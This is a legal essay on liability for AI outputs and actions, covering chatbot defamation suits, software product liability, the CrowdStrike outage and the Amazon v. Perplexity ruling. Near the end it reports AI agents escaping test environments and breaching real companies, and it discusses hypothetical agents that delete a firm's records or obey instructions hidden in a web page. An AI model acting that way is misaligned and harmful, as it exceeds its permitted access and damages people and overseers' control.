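Someone defamed on a forum can sue whoever wrote the post, but when a chatbot makes up the false statement, the only available defendant is the company behind it. Section 230 probably does not protect that company, because nobody else provided the words. Volokh and Jane Bambauer, another law professor, discuss the reasons in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* The company can still win under ordinary libel law, because libel cases are hard for plaintiffs to win, especially well-known ones.

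### What a libel plaintiff has to prove

States word the requirements differently, but a plaintiff generally has to prove four things:

- A false statement of fact about the plaintiff that would harm their reputation. Insults and pure opinions do not count.
- Publication, which here means only that someone other than the plaintiff received the statement. One user's private chat can be enough, but an answer that only the plaintiff has seen is not.
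- Fault on the defendant's part.
- Damage, such as lost customers or emotional distress. Some states presume damage when the accusation is especially serious, such as a crime. Lawyers call this defamation per se.

The required degree of fault depends on who the plaintiff is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court reversed a $500,000 award to an Alabama city commissioner over a civil rights advertisement that contained factual errors. It held that the First Amendment requires a public official to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite is not part of the test. The Court later extended the rule to public figures and explained that a publisher is reckless if it has serious doubts about the truth and publishes anyway. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard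 than in most civil cases, and must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, not just someone else in the organisation.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) set the rule for private figures. A magazine had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a communist. The Supreme Court held that states may choose their own standard for people like Gertz, as long as they require some fault. Most states chose negligence. The Court also held that a private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury but not presumed or punitive damages, a limit it later relaxed for statements on purely private matters. A person prominent in only one controversy counts as a public figure for statements about that controversy.

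*Gertz* makes it difficult for a state to hold developers liable for every false accusation their systems produce, because a plaintiff has to show that the company was at fault.

### Fault when nobody chose the words

Under *Sullivan*, fault depends on what a person knew or suspected about a particular statement. When a model generates a sentence calling someone an embezzler, usually no employee has seen it, so nobody at the company can have doubted it. Plaintiffs therefore have to look for fault elsewhere.

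A private plaintiff could argue that a chatbot's developer was negligent in not designing the system to check accusations of crime against a source before displaying them. The plaintiff would need evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done, which is expensive to gather in a field that changes every few months.

Plaintiffs can also blame the decision to release a product that its maker knew would invent facts. This argument is too broad because all large language models sometimes state falsehoods. Accepting it would make every developer liable for every false accusation, which is close to the liability without fault that *Gertz* forbids. A newspaper is not reckless about each article just because it knows that some will contain errors.

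The argument that best fits *Sullivan* is that the system kept repeating a specific falsehood after someone told the company about it. The company then knew something about that statement, not just about its product in general.

A disclaimer can weaken all of these arguments. Users warned that answers may contain mistakes are less likely to take an accusation as fact, and the company can say it was candid about its design and its decision to release the chatbot. Even after a complaint, it can say that users knew to check. But a disclaimer doesn't identify which sentence is false, and a newspaper could hardly escape a libel suit by printing on every page that some of its stories might be wrong. The disclaimer is also evidence that the company knew about the problem.

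### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) described as apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit that did not involve Walters. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Walters of defrauding and embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group.

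The Georgia court refused to dismiss the suit and gave no explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. After discovery, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025 for three reasons, each sufficient on its own and none involving Section 230.

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of actual fact, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and did not believe the accusation. He checked it, found it was false and never published it.

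Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) that Walters was a nationally known public figure and so had to prove actual malice. Walters pointed out that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent facts. Cason replied that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. She also found no negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and Walters had not shown what more a reasonable company would have done.

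Walters had also suffered no damage, by his own account.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman warns that judging developers by industry standards will lead to costly disputes about what the standards are. He also reads the opinion as implying that taking steps against invented facts always rules out actual malice. That implication goes too far, because a company can spend heavily on accuracy and still ignore a letter about one false sentence. Cason did not have to consider that situation because Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing. Her first reason also depends on the facts of the case, because few people who look up a business have the original court documents and a reporter's habit of checking.

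### Wolf River, Starbuck and Keene

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has almost all the evidence that Walters lacked. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had seen in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had sued other solar companies but never Wolf River, as TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* notes. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the false statements appeared in the generated answer at the top of Google's results, and that Wolf River's executives tried Google's correction tools without success before suing in March 2025.

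The people who read this statement apparently believed it and took their business elsewhere. Wolf River has a good argument that it is a private figure, in which case it would need to prove only negligence to recover for its losses. Its failed attempts to get a correction support a claim of negligence. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether Google is liable.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has sued Meta and Google over statements generated by their AI. The Meta case had settled by October 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), so it produced no ruling on these issues. The Google case survived a motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026 and is still pending in Delaware's Superior Court.

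Starbuck listed 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between August and October 2025. They included accusations that he had raped a minor, and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. In its motion, Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. It did not rely on Section 230 in the motion, and assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI output can be defamatory. Google did not contend that any of the statements was true.

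In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments. She distinguished *Walters* because that court ruled after discovery, with evidence of what the reader had seen and believed. She had no such evidence about Google's disclaimers and declined to assume what they said or who saw them. She added that Delaware law does not require a plaintiff to show that a reader actually believed the statement.

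Some of the allegations that Adams accepted are unlikely to hold up. Starbuck said that Google's AI had admitted that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people its executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) focuses on the second claim, which Adams called "sensational" but would not disregard before discovery. Google objected, persuasively, that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constant falsehood. A chatbot normally has no access to usage records or its designers' motives, and it can make up admissions about them just as easily as it can make up a criminal record.

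His complaints to Google are better evidence. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini chatbot, was spreading falsehoods about him, and tagged the company and its chief executive. An employee contacted him that day, but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department also received letters that his lawyers sent on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The earliest statement in the suit dates from 14 August.

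Google argued that Starbuck had not shown what the letters contained, or that they reached the people responsible for the AI's output. Adams held that he did not have to yet, because under Delaware's lenient rules a claim survives if success is reasonably conceivable. It was possible that the letters identified the same statements and that the responsible people did nothing. Starbuck will eventually have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence. Letters complaining about Bard's old answers would help him less than letters describing the accusations he is suing over.

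Federal courts demand more at this stage, because a claim must be plausible, not merely possible. Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, nevertheless let a similar claim go forward in September 2026 (Reason, *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim*, 2026). The plaintiff, James Keene, worked undercover for the FBI and inspired the television series *Black Bird*. Google's AI Overviews allegedly included a statement that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google argued that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take the Overviews as fact (Mealey's, 2026). Durkin found a dispute over whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

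Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. In his amended complaint of 14 October 2026 (described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026), he says that he complained to Google three times from May 2025, and that the company apologised privately for "an unknown error made by their Artificial Intelligence Platform". He alleges that an Overview repeated the claim about a life sentence in June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint. If he can prove that, it would be strong evidence that Google knew the claim was false. Later Overviews allegedly called him a "drug/gun dealer" and a "drug-dealing kingpin". Those are weaker evidence, because Google would not learn from a complaint about one invented crime that a different accusation is false. Google had not answered the amended complaint by mid-October.

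### The Munich injunction

Under German law, a plaintiff can get a court to stop a false statement without proving fault. In case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google on 28 May 2026 to stop repeating claims that two related publishing companies ran scams, or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers had not asked for damages.

When someone typed one publisher's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and name changes. Its first listed source was a law firm's warning about another company, and that warning did not mention the publishers.

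The judges held that the Overview was Google's own statement, because it answered the question in its own words and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Only Google could influence the algorithms that wrote it. German courts treat ordinary search engines more leniently, because nobody could use the internet without them and they cannot check every page they list. The judges thought neither reason applied to an Overview, because users can find pages without one and Google can compare the Overview's text with the pages it draws on.

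Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that whoever makes a statement is responsible for it even if readers can check it, just as a newspaper is responsible for its front page even if people read no further. They added that an Overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. Cason had given far more weight to the reader's ability to check, but her case concerned one journalist who had checked.

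The judges were also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have no remedy, because they could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, says that the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was not. The ruling is a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance, and Google said it would appeal, according to TechHelp, which cites Reuters.

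An American court could accept this reasoning about authorship and still rule for Google, because a claim for damages would require fault as well as proof that Google is the speaker. American courts are also much more reluctant than German ones to forbid speech before a final judgment.

### The same complaint to a forum and to an AI company

If a forum post accuses a dentist of dealing drugs, she might write to the forum with proof that the accusation is false and get no reply. She still could not hold the forum liable under *Zeran*, because Section 230 protects it whether or not it knew the accusation was false.

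If a chatbot invented the accusation, she could send the same letter to its developer. Section 230 would probably not apply, and the letter would be evidence of fault if she sued over later repetitions. Ignoring the letter might well be negligent if she is a private figure, and if she is a public figure, the letter could help to show that the people responsible knew the statement was false.

The letter would not settle the matter, because American courts have long held that a publisher does not have to believe a bare denial, since guilty people also deny accusations. A newspaper may have a source who contradicts the denial. But a developer can look for a source for its system's accusation, and if there is none, the denial is hard to doubt. The Munich judges made a similar point when they faulted Google for not comparing its Overview with the linked pages even after the publishers complained.

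The developer may also argue that it could not have fixed the problem. A forum can delete a post, but a model has no stored sentence to delete and may word the accusation differently next time. Google argued in Delaware that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have corrected its AI, but Adams found no authority requiring a complaint to include that. Whether a correction was possible will matter more at trial, because a developer is not negligent for failing to do something impossible. The Munich case suggests that correction is sometimes possible, since by the time of the judgment Google's Overviews warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

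A developer that cannot correct an answer can usually block it, for example by making the chatbot refuse questions about the person who complained. Wilkinson feared in *Zeran* that liability after notice would lead hosts to delete whatever anyone objected to, and a developer has the same incentive. A politician could use a complaint about one invented crime to remove true reports of a real one from a chatbot's answers. Blocking a name would also affect everyone else who has it. Unlike deletion by a host, though, blocking would leave people's posts and the true reports online.

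## When software counts as a defective product

Libel law compensates people who suffer because others believed something false about them. It does not cover someone who breathes a poisonous gas after a chatbot or software agent makes a mistake. That person has to rely on the law of physical injury, mainly negligence and strict product liability. Judges developed strict product liability for things like cars, tyres and insecticides. To apply it to software, a plaintiff has to show that the software was a product and that it was defective.

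### Who is liable, and for which defects

Strict product liability covers every business that sells a defective product, from the factory to the shop. A shop that sells a kettle with a faulty switch is liable to the customer who gets a shock, even if nobody at the shop could have found the fault. Some states, however, protect shops that only resell. The usual reasons for the rule are that businesses can bear the cost of accidents better than victims, and that victims struggle to prove carelessness inside a factory.

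It is less clear who counts as a seller online. A customer named Oberdorf bought a dog collar from an outside vendor on Amazon's marketplace. The collar's ring broke, and the recoiling leash blinded her in one eye. The trial judge held that Amazon was not a seller and that Section 230 barred her claims. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, a Third Circuit panel held that Amazon was a seller. The full court later set aside the panel's ruling and the case settled, so that ruling is not a precedent.

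A company that supplies a part is liable if the part itself is defective, or if the company played a substantial role in fitting it into a design that proved dangerous. The maker of a sound bolt is not liable merely because a carmaker put it in the wrong place. When the software agent ordered two cleaners and ran the dispenser that released them together, the victim could consider suing the dispenser's maker, the company that sold the agent, and the developer of the language model inside it. The developer would argue that its model, like the bolt, was a sound part used in the wrong place. The victim would answer that a model that cannot tell which cleaners are dangerous together is a defective part in any cleaning product.

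New Jersey's product liability statute, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, lists three kinds of defect, and most states recognise the same three:

- A manufacturing defect, where the product departs from the maker's own specifications or from otherwise identical units.
- A failure to warn, where the product lacks adequate warnings or instructions.
- A design defect, where the plan itself is faulty, so that every unit built to it is dangerous.

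Manufacturing defects are rare in software, because every download is practically identical. A bug affects every copy, so lawyers usually treat it as a design defect. New Jersey's wording could also support calling it a manufacturing defect, since a program with a bug departs from its maker's "design specifications" or "performance standards". That would help plaintiffs, who could hold the maker to its own specification without having to propose a better design. The argument is much weaker for a language model, because nobody writes down the right answer to every prompt.

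### Two tests for a defective design

Courts use two tests for defective design, and some states use both. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set them out under Florida law in *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling about a fatal Tesla crash.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it does not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. The test works well for a kettle that gives shocks, but it gives less guidance about a new kind of software, because users may have no settled idea of how safe it should be. Advertising can also raise their expectations above what the software can do.

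Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. This involves weighing the harm the alternative would have prevented against its drawbacks, including expense and any loss of usefulness. Florida requires expert testimony to prove a design defect. Under either test, a maker does not have to sell the safest possible design and is not liable for every accident involving its product.

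In an invented example, a chatbot has ten million users, and two of them die each year because of something it told them. If each death is valued at $10 million, a safeguard that detects and ends dangerous conversations would save $10 million a year by halving the deaths. It would cost $2 million a year to run and would end some useful conversations by mistake. Users have a billion conversations a year, each worth $0.50 to them.

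| Yearly figures | 1% wrongly blocked | 2% wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 1, worth $10 million | 1, worth $10 million |
| Running cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Useful conversations lost | 10 million, worth $5 million | 20 million, worth $10 million |
| Total cost of the safeguard | $7 million | $12 million |
| Is leaving it out a defect? | Yes | No |

The safeguard's costs equal its benefits when it wrongly blocks 1.6% of conversations. The outcome of a lawsuit would therefore depend on the error rate, which the company can measure but the plaintiff can learn only through discovery, and on the value of a conversation, which nobody can measure well. If each conversation were worth $1, the safeguard would cost $12 million even at the lower error rate, and leaving it out would not be a defect.

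The two sides would argue just as much over the number of lives saved. A fall from two deaths a year to one could easily be due to chance, so experts would have to rely on simulated conversations. The company's lawyers would call those unrealistic.

A plaintiff can also choose which alternative design to propose. Suppose a second safeguard shows a warning but doesn't block any conversations. It costs the same $2 million and prevents only a quarter of the deaths, but it would still save $5 million a year. Leaving it out would therefore be a defect even where leaving out the stronger safeguard was not.

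The consumer-expectations test might give a different result on the same facts. If ordinary users do not expect a chatbot to give advice that kills people, the chatbot could fail that test at either error rate.

Negligence depends on the maker's conduct, while strict liability depends on the condition of the product. The difference is clearest for a shop that sold a defective product and for manufacturing defects, where one bad unit can slip past careful inspection. It nearly disappears in design cases under the risk-utility test, because a maker that rejected a reasonable, safer design despite a foreseeable danger has usually been careless too. Negligence still matters for software because it applies to services as well as products, so a claim does not depend on whether software is a product. It also covers careless acts that leave the design unchanged, such as an employee switching off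 a safeguard.

### Whether software is a product

The usual starting point is section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, writes the Restatements to summarise state law, and courts can choose whether to follow them. Section 19 defines a product as tangible personal property that someone distributes commercially for use or consumption. Other items count if they are distributed and used in a context similar enough to that of tangible property. Software is not tangible, so plaintiffs have to argue that the context in which it is distributed and used is similar enough.

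American judges had already faced this problem with printed information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit considered a suit by two mushroom enthusiasts who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had not written or edited the text.

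Judge Joseph Sneed distinguished the book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. He thought that liability without fault would seriously discourage people from sharing ideas. The plaintiffs proposed limiting such liability to books that teach people to do dangerous things. Sneed replied that ideas are often closely linked to action, and that he could not draw a firm line between a book on how to exercise and one on how to live well. He also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. The publisher did not have to print a warning either, because it could not know what to warn about without checking the text.

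The plaintiffs had a stronger argument when they compared the guide to an aeronautical chart. Several courts had held that such charts were products, although they are also printed information that people rely on. In one of those cases, *Fluor v. Jeppesen*, the chart had failed to show the highest land near a landing site, contrary to its own design standards. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was like a book about how to use a compass. He added that software might also be a product when it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

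Sneed's remark about software was an aside, since the case did not involve any. His distinction is also less firm than he suggested, because a mushroom guide and a pilot's chart both describe nature to someone who may die if the description is wrong. The better justification for treating them differently is that a pilot follows a chart mechanically, often with no chance to question it, while a reader can weigh a book against other knowledge. By that reasoning, a program that controls a chemical dispenser clearly belongs with the compass, because it releases the chemicals without anyone reading its output first. Chatbot advice is harder to place, since a person reads it and decides what to do.

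The Third Circuit refused to treat a formula as a product in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020). New Jersey courts used a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whom to release before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for the score after her son was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a court had released days earlier. The judges rejected her claim because the foundation did not distribute the score commercially, which Rodgers did not contest, and because the score was not even remotely like tangible property. They agreed with the trial judge that information, guidance and recommendations are not products.

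The American Law Institute's *Third Circuit Turns to Restatement 3rd of Torts in Products Liability Claim* (2020) presents *Rodgers* as a case about whether software is a product, which makes the ruling sound broader than it was. The score in that case was a recommendation to a judge, and nobody sold it to the public. The opinion is also non-precedential, so it does not bind later panels. The ruling is a poor guide to cases about an app that a company sells to millions of people, although it could help the developer of a free model.

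Trial judges have reached different conclusions about whether apps are products. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a man sued the ride-hailing company after a driver who was allegedly looking at its app hit him. A Florida judge held that the app was a product because the claim was about its design, not about ideas expressed in it. The same year, a federal judge in California held in *Jackson v. Airbnb* that the rental platform was more like a service. Both judges could have been right, because the Florida plaintiff blamed the way the app required a driver's attention, whereas the California case concerned a shooting at a rented house. A federal judge in Florida has since allowed product claims over the design of a chatbot app.

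A European Union directive expressly counts software as a product. In the United States, whether software counts as a product will probably keep depending on which part of it caused the harm, since one app can have both a defective alarm and a page of bad advice. The question doesn't arise when the software is built into a machine, because the machine is plainly a product.

### A car that did not stop

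On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane and controls its speed. He had also pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles per hour on a road where Autopilot's limit was 45. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but it did not brake or sound a warning. It hit the Chevrolet, which struck a young couple standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

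In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Benavides's family and Angulo blamed several features of the design, including that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. The owner's manual reserved the steering feature for highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on the country road where McGee crashed. They also argued that the car did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months it had shut McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, and he often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and driving off again.

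Tesla answered that its design met industry standards in 2019, which left drivers to decide when to use such features. It argued that the plaintiffs were calling the car defective for failing to stop people from being irresponsible. McGee had admitted that watching the road was his job and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

The plaintiffs' strongest evidence under the risk-utility test concerned roads. They said that General Motors already sold a system that worked only on roads it was designed for, which would make it hard to dismiss such a limit as impractical. They also said that federal crash investigators had recommended such a limit in 2017. Tesla's manual showed that the company knew where the feature was unsuitable.

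The evidence that the design had caused the crash was weaker. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Bloom let the design claim go to trial anyway, because an injury can have more than one legal cause. The plaintiffs needed evidence that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor, but they did not have to rule out that McGee would have been just as careless in another car. Their experts said Autopilot had made drivers complacent, and McGee testified that he expected it to avoid a collision.

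In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent at fault. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from the company and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, according to Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site summarising an Electrek report. *Benavides* is unusual because the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that a driver with McGee's share of the blame would have recovered nothing in most states, where plaintiffs lose if they were mostly at fault.

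Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reported that Tesla planned to appeal. Tesla also argued that a pre-trial agreement capped punitive damages at three times the compensation, which would reduce the total it owed to roughly $170 million. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or apply a cap of that size, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

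Older product cases rarely had evidence like the car's record of McGee's shutouts. A ladder maker has to guess how people misuse its ladders, but a software company often has a log of how people use its product. The log can show that the company could foresee a misuse, and a company that updates its software remotely can also act on what it learns.

### A faulty update and the economic loss rule

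On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights, had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and put its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October, alleging that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error (The Star, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). If that is true, the risk-utility comparison is much easier than for the chatbot's safeguard, because the test would have cost almost nothing and would not have blocked anyone's work.

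Delta's difficulty is that its loss was financial. The economic loss rule generally stops a plaintiff who has lost only money from suing in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence and product liability, so the plaintiff has to rely on a contract. People can sue in tort if a product injures them or damages property other than the product itself, but a business generally cannot do so over sales it lost because a program malfunctioned. One reason for the rule is that buyers and sellers can agree in advance who will bear that risk and set the price accordingly. Another is that a single fault in widely used software can cost huge numbers of businesses money, and tort law has no obvious point at which to cut off liability.

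Delta did have a contract with CrowdStrike, signed in 2022, but it capped CrowdStrike's liability and excluded indirect losses, which would include much of what an airline loses when its flights stop. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe rejected Delta's general arguments for escaping the economic loss rule. She observed that both companies were sophisticated businesses that could have agreed to avoid the rule, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

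Ellerbe let two important claims continue, gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) and computer trespass. According to CrowdStrike, as reported in Fox 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta had alleged a confidential relationship between the companies, which courts rarely find in ordinary business dealings. On the trespass claim, Delta said it had opted out of automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had entered its computers without permission.

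Press reports disagreed about who had won. The Star, carrying a Reuters story, emphasised that Delta could sue, while Transportation Today described the case as mostly dismantled. If the liability cap holds, Transportation Today's description is probably closer to the result, since CrowdStrike expects to owe no more than single-digit millions of dollars. Georgia judges must let a claim proceed at this stage unless it is certain to fail, so the ruling is weak evidence that Delta can prove gross negligence. That claim is still worth pursuing, because many courts will not enforce a cap against a grossly negligent party.

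Passengers who sued CrowdStrike over the same outage had no contract with it. A federal court in Texas dismissed their proposed class action in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced.

Licence terms give software companies less protection against claims by injured people. A bystander such as Angulo never agreed to them. Even a buyer who clicked "accept" has some protection, because the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted presumes that it is unfair to exclude damages for injuries from consumer goods. The same software error can therefore cost its maker hundreds of millions of dollars if it harms a pedestrian but very little if it grounds an airline.

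### Agents that delete files or enter other people's systems

Suppose a small firm tells an AI agent to free up space on its server, and the agent deletes the customer records. The firm could propose a simple alternative design that asks for confirmation before any irreversible deletion. But its loss is mostly financial, so to avoid the economic loss rule it would have to argue that the records were property separate from the agent. Courts have not settled whether data counts as property for this purpose. The agent's terms of service would probably cap the developer's liability. The developer could also try to reduce the award or defeat the claim by blaming the firm for giving the agent permission to delete files and for not keeping a backup.

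Section 230 would do little to protect the developer, because the firm is not suing over anything the developer published and no other person provided the command that erased the records. The defence would be more plausible if the agent had followed instructions that a stranger hid in a web page. The stranger would have provided those instructions, and *Green v. AOL* supports treating even a harmful program as information. The firm could reply that its claim is about an agent that obeys strangers, and that the developer can fix that without deciding what anyone may publish.

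An agent can also harm people who never chose to use it by entering their computers. The main federal law against this is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows criminal charges and civil suits against anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the Act to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

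The case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, and that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity refused to have the assistant identify itself, a step that would have let Amazon block it, and in March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

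The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. It reasoned that the law punishes a person who gains access, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the person gaining access to Amazon was the user. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of people who used an AI browser. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

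The ruling depends heavily on how Comet works. Some agents run on their developer's own computers and contact other sites from there, and a court could find that those developers do gain access to those sites. The judges also declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its users. Goldman, commenting on the same post, noted that Ticketmaster once won against the maker of software that ticket brokers used to buy up seats, and asked whether Amazon might yet win on other legal theories.

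The court's description of the assistant helps an injured person more than its holding does. If an agent is a tool, its maker cannot easily blame it for the harm, just as a sawmaker cannot easily blame a saw. Whether the user accessed a website also matters little to whether the agent was defective, because Perplexity's servers chose each step. A court applying product law could accept the whole ruling and still hold an agent's developer liable for a dangerous design.

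A developer cannot blame the user when it runs the agent itself. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had breached three companies. Some of Anthropic's prompts had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left the models connected to real systems. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that lawyers generally think neither company is likely to have violated the hacking law, because the law requires intentional access and no human decided to break in.

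If a developer's own AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may have no claim under hacking law, which requires intent. Negligence law does not, and a test environment that fails to contain the agent is a plausible example of carelessness. But the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, could still block the claim, because most of the company's costs would be for investigating the breach and securing its systems. The claim would be stronger if the agent had destroyed equipment or injured someone.

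The victim of the two cleaners was physically injured, so the economic loss rule would not bar the claim, but causation could be difficult to prove. The victim would need to know why the agent chose those two products and what information it had about them when it started the dispenser. The agent might choose differently if given the same instruction again, so testing it after the accident might prove nothing. The best evidence would be the agent's record of its steps, which the developer probably holds and may delete on a schedule. The victim's lawyer would want to write to the developer within days to demand that it keep the record.

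## Product-design claims against social media platforms

Someone hurt by a car can sue over its design without a court asking whether the carmaker was acting as a publisher. Lawyers for people harmed through social media have tried to bring the same kind of claim. Their complaints leave out the posts and blame a design choice, such as an endless feed or a missing age check. The lawyers argue that the company made that choice, so the claim is about its own conduct and not about information that someone else provided.

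Calling a complaint a product claim does not by itself avoid Section 230, because courts that follow *Barnes* look at the duty behind a claim rather than its label. The claim can do so only if the feature is dangerous for some reason other than what users said to each other through it, and courts disagree about how to determine that.

### Grindr and the speed filter

Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, and used them to send strangers to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick complained repeatedly and said he got only automatic replies. The facts resemble those of Cecilia Barnes's dispute with Yahoo, but Herrick's lawyers sued Grindr as the maker of a defective product, arguing that the app could not detect impersonators or keep abusive users out.

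In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over fake profiles that Herrick's former boyfriend had created to impersonate him. The judges thought the safeguards Herrick wanted were all ways of finding and removing the former boyfriend's material, which is a publisher's job. The app had shown strangers how far away the fake "Herrick" was, but it did that for every user, with information that users supplied. Herrick also said Grindr should have warned him about impersonation. That claim failed partly because he had closed his own account before the fake profiles appeared, so a warning to users would not have helped him.

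In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a negligent-design claim against Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat. The app had a filter that printed the user's current speed on a picture. In May 2017, one of three young men in a car in Wisconsin opened the filter while they were driving at more than 110 miles per hour. Minutes later the car hit a tree and all three died. Parents sued Snap, saying it knew that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for reaching 100 miles per hour.

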